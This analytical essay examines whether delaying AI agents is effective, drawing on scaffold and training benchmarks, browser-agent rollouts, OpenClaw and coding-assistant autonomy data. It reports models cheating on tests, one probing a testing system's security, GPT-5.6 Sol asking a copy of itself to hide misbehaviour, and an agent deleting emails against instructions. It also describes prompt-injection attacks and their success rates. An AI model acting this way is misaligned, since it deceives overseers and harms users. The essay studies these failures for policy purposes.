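Slightly more than half of the improvement came from letting the model act, see the result and try again. The rest came from tools designed for a language model. For example, SWE-agent shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time and rejects edits that contain obvious errors. Removing its editing tool lowered the score from 18% to about 10%. One search tool led the model to read through every result, and the model did worse with it than with no search tool.

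Other scaffolds produced larger gains. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's scores on the smaller set ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold, and concludes that risk assessments must allow for improvements by outsiders. So GPT-4 had a real overhang, but a tenfold improvement on a very low score did not make it dangerous. Even with the best scaffold, it was a mediocre programmer that failed more than 70% of the problems.

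*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) credits the breakthrough on SWE-bench to scaffolding rather than larger models. That is reasonable for 2024, but simple scaffolds have since caught up with elaborate ones. In July 2025, according to SWE-bench's website, a 100-line scaffold solved 65% of a set of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* used a similarly minimal scaffold for nearly every model on the same 500 problems. By September 2026, scores ranged from 7.8% for the weakest model to 97% for Claude Opus 5. Changing the scaffold made much less difference, and models scored slightly lower with their developers' own products than with the minimal scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with the minimal scaffold and 85.8% with Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with the minimal scaffold and 76.4% with Codex. The highest scores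 probably overstate the models' ability, because the problems and their solutions are public and the research group Epoch AI sees a high risk that models were trained on them.

METR's time-horizon tests support the same conclusion. METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds by recalculating time horizons on many random resamples of the results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simplest loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. The comparison may slightly disadvantage both products, because their makers designed them for use with a person checking in. GPT-5 sometimes finished a task in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

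Gundlach, Brown and colleagues disagree that scaffolds now matter little. They analysed *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs the same models on several scaffolds and records both accuracy and cost. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. After allowing for cost and the choice of test, scaffolds explained more of the differences in accuracy than models did.

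Their comparison relies heavily on one general scaffold as the baseline, and some of the specialised scaffolds may be tuned too closely to their tests. The effects also varied by model. On GAIA, GPT-4.1 scored about 50% with either of two scaffolds, but Claude Opus 4 scored 65% with one and 58% with the other. Epoch AI also reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together in February 2026.

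Both findings can be true. A good scaffold can still make an agent much cheaper, which lets more people run more agents. But a clever scaffold is now less likely to suddenly turn a leading model into a far more capable agent, because developers now train their models to work well in a plain loop.

### How much training adds

METR (2024) measured the effects of training and scaffolding by testing versions of GPT-4 on the same 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a simple web server, repairing a faulty one, or answering questions using the internet.

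| Model and scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, basic scaffold | 5% |
| GPT-4 as of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% |
| The same model, METR's best scaffold | 38% |

OpenAI's training improved the agent about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. METR's best scaffold had many more tools and a second model that chose the most promising of eight possible actions at each step, but its gain over the basic scaffold was not statistically significant. AutoGPT did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model.

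These results fit those of Yang and colleagues better than they first appear to. In both studies, better tools added only 7 or 8 percentage points once the model had a working loop. The very large percentage gains on SWE-bench come from comparing against a model that couldn't act at all.

METR's comparison probably overstates the effect of training slightly, because its staff spent only a day or two adapting their prompts to the untrained model. But METR could not retrain GPT-4 fully, so it may have missed larger gains that a developer could achieve.

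Much of the training that took GPT-4 from 5% to 30% also made it a usable chatbot, which is a problem for anyone who wants to advance assistive AI while holding back autonomous AI.

Later progress relied more on training models to act. GPT-5 solved 69% of the problems in Vals AI's comparison, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released less than a year later, solved 96.2% with the same scaffold. The gain didn't come from the scaffold, which supports Habryka's prediction, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much came from reinforcement learning and how much from a better underlying model.

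### Cheating as a test of both predictions

Reinforcement learning also brought the problem that Christiano had hoped scaffolds would avoid. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that a model may learn to collect the reward through unintended solutions if developers don't design training tasks carefully. A model that learned this in training may also cheat on tests.

METR (2025) found many cases of cheating by GPT-5, whose time horizon was only a little over two hours. Reward hacking therefore appeared well before agents could replace a skilled employee. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that every model in one analysis tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests. One of those tests had accidentally been made impossible to solve, and a model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security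 alert.

The problem can be serious enough to make a measurement almost useless. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted the source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

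| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable. It also noted that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on training alone.

Christiano was therefore wrong that agents could become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. He also expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference to performance, which also looks wrong. Habryka was right about end-to-end training and largely right about the problems it would cause.

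Christiano was more accurate in predicting that even models trained this way would use tools made for people and reason in steps that people could follow. The best coding models work through an ordinary command line, and METR caught much of GPT-5's cheating by having another AI review its written reasoning. OpenAI has helped keep that reasoning informative by not training models to make it look good.

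Habryka expected a model's written reasoning to become a less faithful guide to what it was doing. There are some signs of this risk. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that people had noticed, but said it could become more worried if future models seemed to behave much better, because they might only have learned to avoid detection.

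The effect of a delay policy depends on which kind of agent it delays as well as on timing. Restricting agents with readable scaffolds in 2023 would have postponed the safer kind without stopping companies from training the less safe kind. By 2026 the distinction had faded because the leading agents combined heavy training with a simple scaffold.

### How cheaply someone could add the training

If developers held back agent training but kept improving their assistants, the size of the later jump would depend on how quickly somebody could add the missing agent abilities. Judging by early figures, this could be very cheap. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so those shares would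 come to $500,000 and $5,000.

AI can now do some of this work itself. Epoch AI describes PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents choose their own data and methods to improve small language models with a fixed amount of compute. According to Maxim AI's *PostTrainBench*, a post on a software vendor's blog, one agent trained a small open-weight Google model to score 89% at calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own trained version. Calling functions is a basic skill for agents because language models use it to operate other software.

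But the same post reports that the agents were still far behind human teams on the full range of tests. Calling a function correctly is also much easier than working for a week without losing track of the goal. The reinforcement learning behind current agents takes an enormous number of attempts, many of them long, so the cost of a short round of fine-tuning in 2023 is probably a poor guide to the cost of training these agents.

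The most useful experiment would take a strong current model with no agent training and measure how long it takes to turn it into a leading agent, but no one has published one. Without it, we have to estimate the clawback largely by judgement. It is probably close to 1 if developers hold back only scaffolds. AutoGPT took 16 days to appear, and a competent loop now takes about 100 lines of code, so almost none of the delay would remain once somebody decided to end it.

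The clawback is probably lower for a delay in training, because building training tasks and running long experiments takes months, and extra money can speed this up only so far. Christiano also expected less clawback in fields that already receive heavy investment, because fewer easy improvements remain. Agents are no longer neglected, as they were in early 2023. But a long halt in agent training could make them neglected again, while stronger models and better chips increased the reward for whoever restarted first.

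Progress on agents has accelerated since 2023 as developers have taken them seriously. METR estimates that the time horizon, which used to double about every seven months, now doubles in less than four. Christiano's argument implies this kind of acceleration when investment in a neglected field rises sharply, but larger models and AI's growing role in research could also explain it. If agents advanced at nearly twice their old pace after a delay, the one-year example above would be fairly realistic, and a danger two years away would arrive almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

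Delaying only the release of agents would avoid part of this loss, because laboratory work on them would continue and would not have to catch up later. The public would still face a jump, but releasing agents gradually to small groups of users would soften it and give some outsiders experience with weaker agents first.

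## Agents that operate computers: whether caution hands the lead to less careful developers

Companies have already tried gradual release with agents that operate a computer or web browser by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Since October 2024, developers have made very different choices about when to release these agents and to whom. Their experience gives some idea of what a company gains by waiting and what happens when another developer doesn't wait.

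### Anthropic's reason for an early release

In October 2024, Anthropic released a public test version of Claude that could control a computer by reading screenshots, working out how far to move the cursor, and clicking. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that the company trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that it learned to use other software faster than the researchers expected. It still used computers poorly. In one recorded demonstration, it stopped working on a coding task and looked at photos of Yellowstone National Park. On OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model of its kind and 70% to 75% for people.

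Anthropic saw this weakness as a reason to release it. The company assigns each model a safety level, and this one needed only Level 2 safeguards, which are less strict than those for models that pose catastrophic risks. Later models might need stricter ones, and if Anthropic first added computer control to one of those models, it would discover the problems of agents in a model that could do serious damage.

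This argument applies Christiano's worry about overhangs to a product. Anthropic thought computer control mainly made it easier for a model to apply skills it already had, and such skills build up unused during a delay. But the argument supports early testing better than early release to everyone. In 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* argued that internal tests can't reproduce everything people do on the web or everything attackers try. That is plausible, but by then the company was collecting the evidence those tests couldn't provide through a pilot with 1,000 volunteers.

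### OpenAI's wait

OpenAI was developing a similar agent. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba criticised Anthropic for releasing one without proper safeguards, and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. A January 2025 update to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) relays a report that OpenAI had delayed its agent because of prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* likewise describes OpenAI as holding back while Microsoft and Anthropic had already released agents.

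It is unclear how long caution delayed OpenAI's agent, Operator. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI planned to launch it in January. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of users on 23 January 2025, about three months after Anthropic released its own agent.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the steps the company took to make Operator safer. On 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, the model was susceptible in 62% of cases with no safeguards, 47% with only written instructions to be careful, and 23% at release. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitoring program caught it.

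The agent also made mistakes when no one was attacking it. OpenAI ran an unprotected version on 100 typical requests and found 13 harmful errors. Five were severe or hard to undo, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Making the agent ask before it completed a purchase or sent a message cut this risk by about 90%. On email sites, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, much as IIHS wants cars to respond when drivers look away. It refused banking transactions.

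Most of these measures made the product safer by making it less autonomous. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in interviews with 35 IBM developers who were building agents. The developers limited what their agents could do because they lacked mature ways to control them otherwise. They were also reluctant to add safeguards that lowered the product's value or threatened its schedule, so they are likely to face pressure to loosen the limits once a competitor offers an agent without them.

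OpenAI's wait to release a computer-using agent changed only what its own customers received and when, because Anthropic's agent was already available. Even the last company to release an agent can prevent a lot of harm by waiting if it has many customers and the harm falls mostly on the agent's owner, as when an outsider hijacks the agent and it deletes the owner's emails. But the first company to build an agent that nobody can control imposes the risk on everyone, including the customers of companies that waited.

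### The browser agents of 2025

The AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, on 9 July 2025. At first, only subscribers who paid $200 a month and some people on a waiting list could use it. According to PPC Land, millions joined the waiting list, and Perplexity made the browser free for everyone on 2 October, 85 days after its release.

In August, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and reported the flaw to Perplexity. One of the researchers writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that their later discoveries showed the whole industry had the same problem. It would therefore be unfair to treat Perplexity as uniquely careless, though it opened its browser to the public within weeks of the August discovery.

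OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. But researchers found serious flaws in Atlas within days of its release, and the consulting firm Gartner advised companies to ban AI browsers, as ITPro reported. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company then used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, which helped it find and fix weaknesses before criminals could use them.

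Anthropic moved more slowly with Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside Google's browser. The company gave it to 1,000 users on 26 August 2025 and expanded access to 10,000 on 16 September, according to release notes from Anthropic (2025). All subscribers to its most expensive individual plan got access in November, and those on its other paid plans got it in December. The agent blocked some categories of website, including financial services, and asked for approval before risky actions unless the user chose an experimental autonomous mode.

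Competition affected even this careful release. When Anthropic announced the pilot, it called browser agents inevitable and said its safety work was especially urgent because other companies' agents were already appearing. A company that believes this will expect a long delay to reduce its influence over the technology without preventing its arrival.

### What the slower release bought

Anthropic has published the share of attacks that succeeded at three points in the rollout. All the figures come from its own tests.

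| Test | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 test cases | 23.6% with no safeguards | 11.2% with the pilot's safeguards |
| November 2025, an automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.6% with the earlier safeguards | 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| August 2026, attacks by professional testers | 16.7% for Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 0% for Claude Opus 5 with current safeguards |

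The programmer and writer Simon Willison called the August 2025 result of 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without complete protection could be a good idea (Willison, 2025). When Anthropic reported the much lower rate in November, it acknowledged that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

The 1.4% figure depended heavily on the test. Stronger attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time nine months later, against the same model with the best safeguards from that November. The two tests also differed in other ways, but the comparison is a good reason not to trust the latest 0% result much. In August 2025, Anthropic had already reached 0% on a small set of browser-specific attacks while other attacks still succeeded.

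Still, the product became much harder to hijack. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that without extra safeguards, the professional testers' attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. Nearly four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from the newer model. Anthropic had trained its models on a growing library of attacks collected from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Software that screens web pages and checks each action dealt with the rest.

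A company that had stopped training for that year would have missed much of this improvement, and one that had released nothing would have had no real-world use to monitor. The record supports a slow release much more than a halt.

Limiting the number of users probably prevented more harm at first than the safeguards did. If each user faces one attack and 11.2% of attacks succeed, a pilot with 1,000 users leads to about 112 hijacked agents. If safeguards cut the success rate to 1.4% but the product is released to a million users, 14,000 agents are hijacked. That is 125 times as many, even though each user's risk is one-eighth of what it was.

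On 26 August 2026, a year after the pilot began, Anthropic moved Claude in Chrome from testing to general release on its paid plans and let it act without asking for approval each time. A classifier, a program trained to recognise unsafe actions, now checks that each action matches the user's request. Anthropic's original computer-control tool had left its test phase a week earlier, after 22 months (Enterprise DNA, 2026). In the browser, at least, the company had an automated check ready before it removed the human approvals, as supporters of delay recommend.

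### OpenClaw

While Anthropic was expanding its pilot, a single Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, released a much less restricted agent to the public in November 2025. After two name changes, it became OpenClaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* explains that this free scaffold runs on the user's own machine and works with whichever language model the user chooses, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and models that run locally. Users send it requests through an app such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it can clear an inbox, book a restaurant, edit files or run commands on the computer. They can add abilities by installing "skills" that other people have written.

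OpenClaw spread fast. Researchers at the security firm Bitsight found 679 copies exposed to the public internet on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 on 8 February, a 47-fold increase in 12 days, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. For later counts of exposed copies, *ASTELD* (2026), a study of how to classify agents, gives more than 500,000, while TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* gives more than a million. These counts are poor estimates of the number of users, because a copy set up safely shouldn't be visible from outside.

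*ASTELD* reports that outsiders could directly take over at least 15,000 of the exposed copies of OpenClaw, and TechTarget says more than 100,000, so roughly 3% to 10% of them were vulnerable to this. Within five months of OpenClaw's sudden popularity, public trackers had listed more than 100 security advisories about it.

The skills were another weak point. TechTarget reports that in early 2026 about 17% of the skills in OpenClaw's public library contained malicious code. Such figures depend on how the skills are checked, though. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a study that ran three scanners over 67,453 submitted skills. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% were flagged by all three. A user who relied on a single scanner could easily install a skill that another would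 have flagged.

OpenClaw could also do damage without an attacker. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told her agent to wait for confirmation before acting, but it deleted hundreds of her emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Yue knows far more about AI safety than most users, but she was relying on an instruction that the model could fail to follow. Software that blocked deletions until she approved them would have been safer.

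Even OpenClaw's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, said that no setup was perfectly secure and that he would not give the agent free access to his own business.

### How companies and Chinese authorities responded

Some companies quickly banned OpenClaw. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report that a Meta executive told his team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The head of a 20-person startup sent his staff a similar warning. TechTarget doubts that bans work well, because employees can install the program without an administrator's permission and ordinary monitoring tools may not detect it.

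Google had more direct control over some users because it owned the model they were using. *Google Bans OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that in March Google suspended hundreds of people who had connected OpenClaw to its Gemini models. Google complained that they had misused login credentials to get the models at a reduced price, but the suspensions show that a model's owner can cut off an agent that somebody else built.

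OpenAI, one of the companies that had been cautious about agents, took a friendlier approach. In February, three months after OpenClaw's first release, it hired Steinberger, who had not been cautious. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reports that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continuing support.

Chinese authorities restricted and promoted OpenClaw at the same time. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received warnings against installing it on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some notices banned it outright, even on personal phones using the company's network, while others only required prior approval. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security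 guidelines* adds that the industry ministry published safety guidance and the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance.

Meanwhile, cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering millions of yuan in subsidies to startups that built on OpenClaw. Tencent, Alibaba and the AI developer MiniMax released versions that people could install with one click. MiniMax's shares had risen by nearly 640% in the two months since its stock-market listing, which The Star attributes partly to excitement over OpenClaw. The central government could act within weeks where it was the employer or owner, but it did not try to remove the software from everyone else's computers.

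OpenClaw moved ahead of the leading laboratories in how much access people gave it, but not in ability, which came mostly from the laboratories' own models. While Anthropic was limiting which websites its browser agent could visit, anyone could connect Claude to OpenClaw and give it access to a whole computer. A company that holds back its own agent but sells the underlying model leaves other people free to release an agent built on that model.

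Some experts saw a benefit in this. One told Goldman (2026) that OpenClaw would teach people a lot about how agents fail before large companies tried them. Anthropic gives the same reason for releasing early, but OpenClaw had several hundred thousand unprepared testers and no company responsible for the results.

### The limit on acting alone

A developer can postpone a dangerous kind of agent only until somebody else builds it. Suppose the leading developer could release such an agent today, and the next developer that won't wait is L months behind. If the leader delays by D months, the first such agent arrives later by

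min(D, L)

that is, by whichever of the two is smaller. With a lead of three months, the results are:

| Leader's delay (D) | First arrival put back by | Time the less careful developer then leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | None |
| 3 months | 3 months | None |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months |

Delaying beyond three months does not postpone the danger any further, and it lengthens the period in which the less careful developer leads.

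As of late 2026, the leading laboratories can overtake one another within weeks, and the best open-weight models are some months behind them. OpenAI released its first computer-using agent about three months after Anthropic did, and Claude for Chrome came out seven weeks after Comet. Release dates are only a rough guide to how far apart developers are, because a company may finish an agent long before releasing it.

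The lag of open-weight models limits how much time the leading laboratories can gain by waiting, even if all of them are willing to wait. Once a sufficiently capable model is available to download, anyone can connect it to a scaffold. If such a model becomes available six months after the leaders reach the same ability, they can gain at most six months by waiting together.

A lead of a few months can also seem safer than it is. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer three months ahead has an agent that handles tasks only about 1.8 times as long as its rival's, and a developer six months ahead has one that handles tasks about 3.2 times as long. Time-horizon estimates for the strongest models are also very uncertain, so a leader would have trouble using them to measure its lead, especially when rivals keep their best models private.

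That uncertainty shortens the wait that makes sense. Suppose each month by which the danger is postponed is worth b, and each month with a less careful developer in front costs k. Waiting longer gains b per month if the leader is still ahead and loses k per month if it is not. The best time to stop waiting is when the chance that someone has already overtaken it reaches

b / (b + k)

If a month with a less careful developer in the lead does three times as much harm as a month of postponement does good, the leader should stop waiting once the chance that it has been overtaken reaches 25%. A leader that thinks its lead is equally likely to be any length from zero to six months should therefore wait only six weeks, even though its average estimate of the lead is three months.

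A company might still wait longer to protect its customers or to avoid releasing something it considers unsafe. In August 2026, OpenAI decided to slow development of its Astra model until it had safeguards for the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic has also briefly paused some training while continuing to argue that developers should slow down together, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

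### When followers depend on the leader

The formula treats the follower's progress as independent of the leader's, which is often wrong. A follower may build on the leader's models, copy its published methods, or raise money because the leader has shown that a product works. If a delay of D months slows the follower by a fraction φ of that time, the follower arrives after L + φD months instead of L. The leader stays in front as long as

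D < L / (1 − φ)

With L = 3 and φ = ½, the leader can wait almost six months without losing its place, twice as long as before.

OpenClaw is evidence that independent developers depend on leading laboratories' models. When its creator, Steinberger, joined OpenAI, he wrote that he wanted to build an agent even his mother could use, and that this would require "access to the very latest models and research" (*OpenClaw and OpenAI*, 2026). If the programmer who had just built the most popular independent agent thought he needed these models, many less successful developers probably need them too.

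But φ is high only if the leader withholds what the follower needs. Delaying an agent while still selling the model has almost no effect on someone like Steinberger in 2025. To slow him down, the leader would have to hold back the model as well, or forbid customers to use it in unrestricted agents and enforce the ban. Either would cost it revenue, and holding back the model would also take a useful assistant away from everyone else. OpenClaw users can also switch to an open-weight model, though it may be less capable.

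Large competitors train their own models, so they depend less on the leader, but they still learn from its publications. Anthropic reported that getting computer control working took a lot of trial and error, and that progress was quick afterwards. A rival that knows the approach works can skip some of the trial and error. Safety knowledge also spreads through publications, as it did from Brave's study of Comet to OpenAI's Atlas, so a leader that kept everything secret to preserve its lead would also make its rivals' agents less safe.

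Being first may be worth less commercially than developers think. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a later product that also operates a computer, in July 2025. According to The Information, its use peaked around the launch at four million paying users a week, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying weekly users, and it missed some of the company's internal goals. A rival that had spent six more months making its own agent safer could still have entered the market. Short delays therefore lose developers less money, but this has no bearing on dangers that begin inside a laboratory, which don't depend on a product having customers.

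### Rules that cover every developer

Shared rules change the lead, L, because it becomes the gap to the nearest developer that the rules don't cover. Suppose three laboratories are within a month of one another and the next developer is six months behind. One laboratory acting alone can postpone a dangerous agent by a month at most. If all three have to wait, they can postpone it by up to six months, or longer if the rules also cover the fourth developer. A rule that covered everyone able to build the agent would remove the limit on the delay.

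A rule to delay agents that operate computers would be easier to enforce on the companies that train leading models than on the people who write scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Few companies can train a leading model, so a government could supervise them far more easily than everyone who might write a scaffold. OpenClaw's software is free to copy, and China's restrictions reached only the offices where the state could give orders. The government would have to act before a model's parameters became public, since a later rule could punish misuse but could not take back the copies.

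## Coding assistants: whether demand for autonomy overtakes a delay

Even a rule that bound every AI developer would have to withstand demand from people who want to use agents. Programmers are the best group for studying this demand because they moved from assistants to agents within a few years and their tools recorded much of what they did.

### From suggested lines to hours of work

In 2018, a team at X, Google's experimental laboratory, began a project called Pitchfork to see how machine learning could improve how people write code. In a talk published by Conffab, a speaker from the project recalls that nobody at Google was interested and that people asked why anyone would need machine learning for coding. Companies were selling such tools within a few years.

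| Date | Step | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot | Accepts or rejects each suggested piece of code |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Describes a problem, then copies, runs and corrects the answer |
| March 2023 | AutoGPT appears | Sets a goal and watches, though the agent often gets stuck |
| February 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude Code | Sets a task, then approves each action or turns approvals off |
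| Early 2026 | Groups of agents work for hours | Sets a larger goal and steps in when something goes wrong |

Claude Code came out nearly four years after Copilot, although no policy had delayed agents. People were eager for agents as soon as AutoGPT appeared, but GPT-4 was too weak to do the work, even with the better scaffolds of 2024. The assistive stage ended quickly once models were good enough to act on their own.

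Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic added to its production systems before Claude Code's launch, and that Claude wrote more than 80% by May 2026. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. Use has also spread beyond AI companies. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

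These figures are a better measure of how much people use AI than of how much autonomy they give it. A programmer who accepts one suggested line after another can produce a file that is 90% AI-written without delegating anything. To tell whether demand for autonomy has grown, we need to know whether the programmer or the AI chooses each next step.

### Gwern's prediction

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern predicted that people would not be content with assistive AI for long. Gwern was responding to Karnofsky's proposal to build tools that recommend actions and leave people to carry them out. Gwern thinks agents will be more intelligent than such tools and outcompete them commercially.

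The commercial argument starts from Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. If a person's checks take a fraction h of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, a trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can become at most twice as fast.

The law also implies that the pressure to remove the person grows as AI improves. Suppose a programming task takes an hour, including 15 minutes of human checking, and the AI then becomes ten times faster.

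| | AI's work | Human checks | Total | Speed-up from removing the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.3 times |
| After | 4.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 19.5 minutes | 4.3 times |

The checks take no longer than before, but they now account for more than three-quarters of the total time. Gwern adds that people may stop contributing much to quality. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

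Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, whereas an agent can try something, see what happens and look for the information it lacks. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose just to answer questions, as a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

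Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many agents failing together could slow or even stop adoption, "but the pressure will always be there".

### How well the prediction fits

Programmers moved to agents as soon as agents worked, as Gwern expected. Cost was less of an attraction than the essay suggests, at least early on. SWE-agent cost far more per solved problem than asking the same model for a single answer. But it solved many more problems, and each solution cost less than $2, far less than an hour of a programmer's time.

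Programmers also wanted AI before there was proof that it saved time. METR's first trial found that AI slowed programmers down, yet some refused to give it up for the second trial. A policy that relies on people waiting for good evidence before they adopt agents would probably fail.

The argument about intelligence fits language models less well. They acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how the tools in Gwern's essay learn. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern notes how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after only this kind of training. Acting became important later, when developers used reinforcement learning to train models to complete long tasks. So a developer can build a very good adviser without letting it act, but probably can't stay at the frontier of software engineering that way.

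Gwern also points readers to a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued that narrow AI tools would win commercially despite the benefits of agency. Contrary to his prediction, the leading coding products so far are general agents that can run almost any command. Drexler may still be right about fields where mistakes do more damage and are harder to undo.

### When users stop approving each step

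Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence on how much freedom people give agents. It examined Claude Code sessions and nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, it measured how long each "turn" lasted. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

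The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

People also changed how they supervised the agent. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on full auto-approval.

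| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The auto-approval figures, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone with 750 sessions therefore reached that number within five months, averaging about five sessions a day. These heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start, so the figures probably overstate how much experience changes a typical person's mind. Even so, a delay of several years can't rely on a safeguard that a large group of users turns off within five months.

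A rough calculation shows why programmers turn off approval prompts. If checking an action takes ten seconds and a programmer's time is worth $90 an hour, each approval costs 25 cents. The check is worthwhile only if it prevents an expected loss of at least that much, such as a one-in-1,000 chance of a $250 mistake. If a better model makes such mistakes a tenth as often, each one would have to cost $2,500 to justify the check. Programmers also have little reason to count losses that fall on other people, so they may drop approvals that are still worthwhile for society.

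Experienced users interrupt Claude more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they have changed how they supervise it rather than stopped. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting only partly support it. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In these cases, users were mostly trying to get the job done well. The figures don't show how many dangerous actions users missed, or whether programmers become complacent as drivers do.

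People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among agents that customers had built, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic believes both figures are too high because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Claude Code compensates a little by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

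### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Unlike a capability overhang, users can close this gap without a new scaffold or more training. The agent is already on their computers, and they only have to change a setting or assign it a harder task.

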